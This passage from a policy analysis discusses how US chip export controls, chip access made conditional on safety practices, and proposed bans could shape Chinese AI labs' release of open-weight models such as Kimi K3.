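Strict enforcement would make Chinese labs more dependent on other companies to run their models, which gives them a reason to publish the weights, but the models would be weaker. The labs would also have more reason to distill American models and to move their engineers onto Huawei's software. A severe shortage could end openness. In ChinaTalk's secrecy scenario, the state persuades other labs to hand over computing power to one favoured company, which then works closely with the security services. Such a company would publish fewer dangerous weights, but outsiders would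 know almost nothing about its safety work.

Rhodium expects a muddled mix of the two policies, because of fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House. That would be bad for both strategy and the labs' conduct, since a lab has little reason to change its habits in return for access it might lose in six months. Rhodium says that even managed access would first require the United States to end chip smuggling and unregulated chip rental.

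### Chips in exchange for safety

The United States already attaches conditions to chip sales, but they concern customers and money. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* describes conditional exports with revenue-sharing as an attempt to keep some leverage, and reports that critics fear American companies could finance their own replacements. Washington could instead make sales conditional on safety practices, such as testing each flagship model without guardrails, publishing the results by launch, admitting outside evaluators and withholding the weights of any model that crosses an agreed red line.

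Most of these conditions would be cheap for the labs. Even an extensive set of automated tests costs less to run than a used car, while access to thousands of Nvidia chips is worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Keeping a flagship model's weights private would cost a start-up much more, but the extra chips would let it earn money from the closed version. Renting out chips suits this kind of bargain better than selling them, because a cloud company can end the lease if the lab breaks its promise, but nobody can take back an H200 once it is in China.

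The earlier formula shows how well the conditions would have to work, again using invented figures (*b* = 0.1 and *h* = 4).

| Policy | t | q | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 9 | 12% | −0.42 |
| Conditional access, labs comply | 4 | −5% | −0.60 |
| Conditional access, labs evade | 4 | 5% | −0.20 |

A negative *q* means that the conditions make a dangerous release less likely than it would have been without chip controls. In this example, conditional access beats strict enforcement only if compliance is high enough to bring *q* down to about zero, which would cancel all of denial's effect on open releases.

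Labs could easily evade the conditions if compliance were judged by their own reports. It is hard to imagine DeepSeek admitting American inspectors, and Chinese labs would suspect that any finding by CAISI might be used to justify new restrictions. They might accept Chinese evaluators more readily. Concordia AI has tested a DeepSeek model under terms that prevented DeepSeek from revising the findings, and a lab could show such a report to an American cloud company. Beijing would still have to tolerate its leading companies meeting conditions set in Washington, which would be more likely if American labs had to meet the same conditions.

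### Controls on the models themselves

Governments can try to restrict models instead of chips. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, an analysis for Lawfare, a legal publication, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, so export controls work only at the right chokepoints. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers. An order couldn't shut down K3 in this way, because thousands of people may have copies.

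The United States has its best chance to intervene in the development of a Chinese open model before the weights exist. It can limit the lab's access to training chips, rented data centres and American models to distill. The lab and Beijing decide whether to publish the weights. After publication, the remaining point of control is the hardware needed to run the model. Most people will use a model as large as K3 through a hosting company, and many of the biggest hosts are American. Washington could require these American hosts to check their customers and run guardrails. Those rules would not cover a small model that fits on a gaming computer, or a foreign intelligence service with its own servers.

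According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, some officials suggested going further after K3's release, with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. The industry campaigned against these measures. Feng (2026) reported on the argument in Silicon Valley in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source models*.

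A US ban on Chinese open models would do little to prevent a catastrophe. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) points out that everyone outside the United States could still use the models, and that a ban could undo progress in safety talks with Beijing. Criminals in the United States would keep their copies even after law-abiding companies deleted theirs. If a ban had been in place, Hugging Face would have had to investigate its break-in without GLM-5.2. A ban might make open releases less rewarding for Chinese labs, but most of their users are outside the United States.

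*Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler 2026) rejects both a general ban and ignoring the risks. Tech Policy Press also opposes bans, but wants developers of open models to meet similar risk-reduction requirements to developers of closed ones. American regulators can't easily make Moonshot comply, but they can prohibit American cloud companies from hosting its models unless it does. Moonshot has too few chips to serve all its customers and depends on those companies to serve the rest, so chip denial gives Washington some leverage over Moonshot even after it has published the weights.
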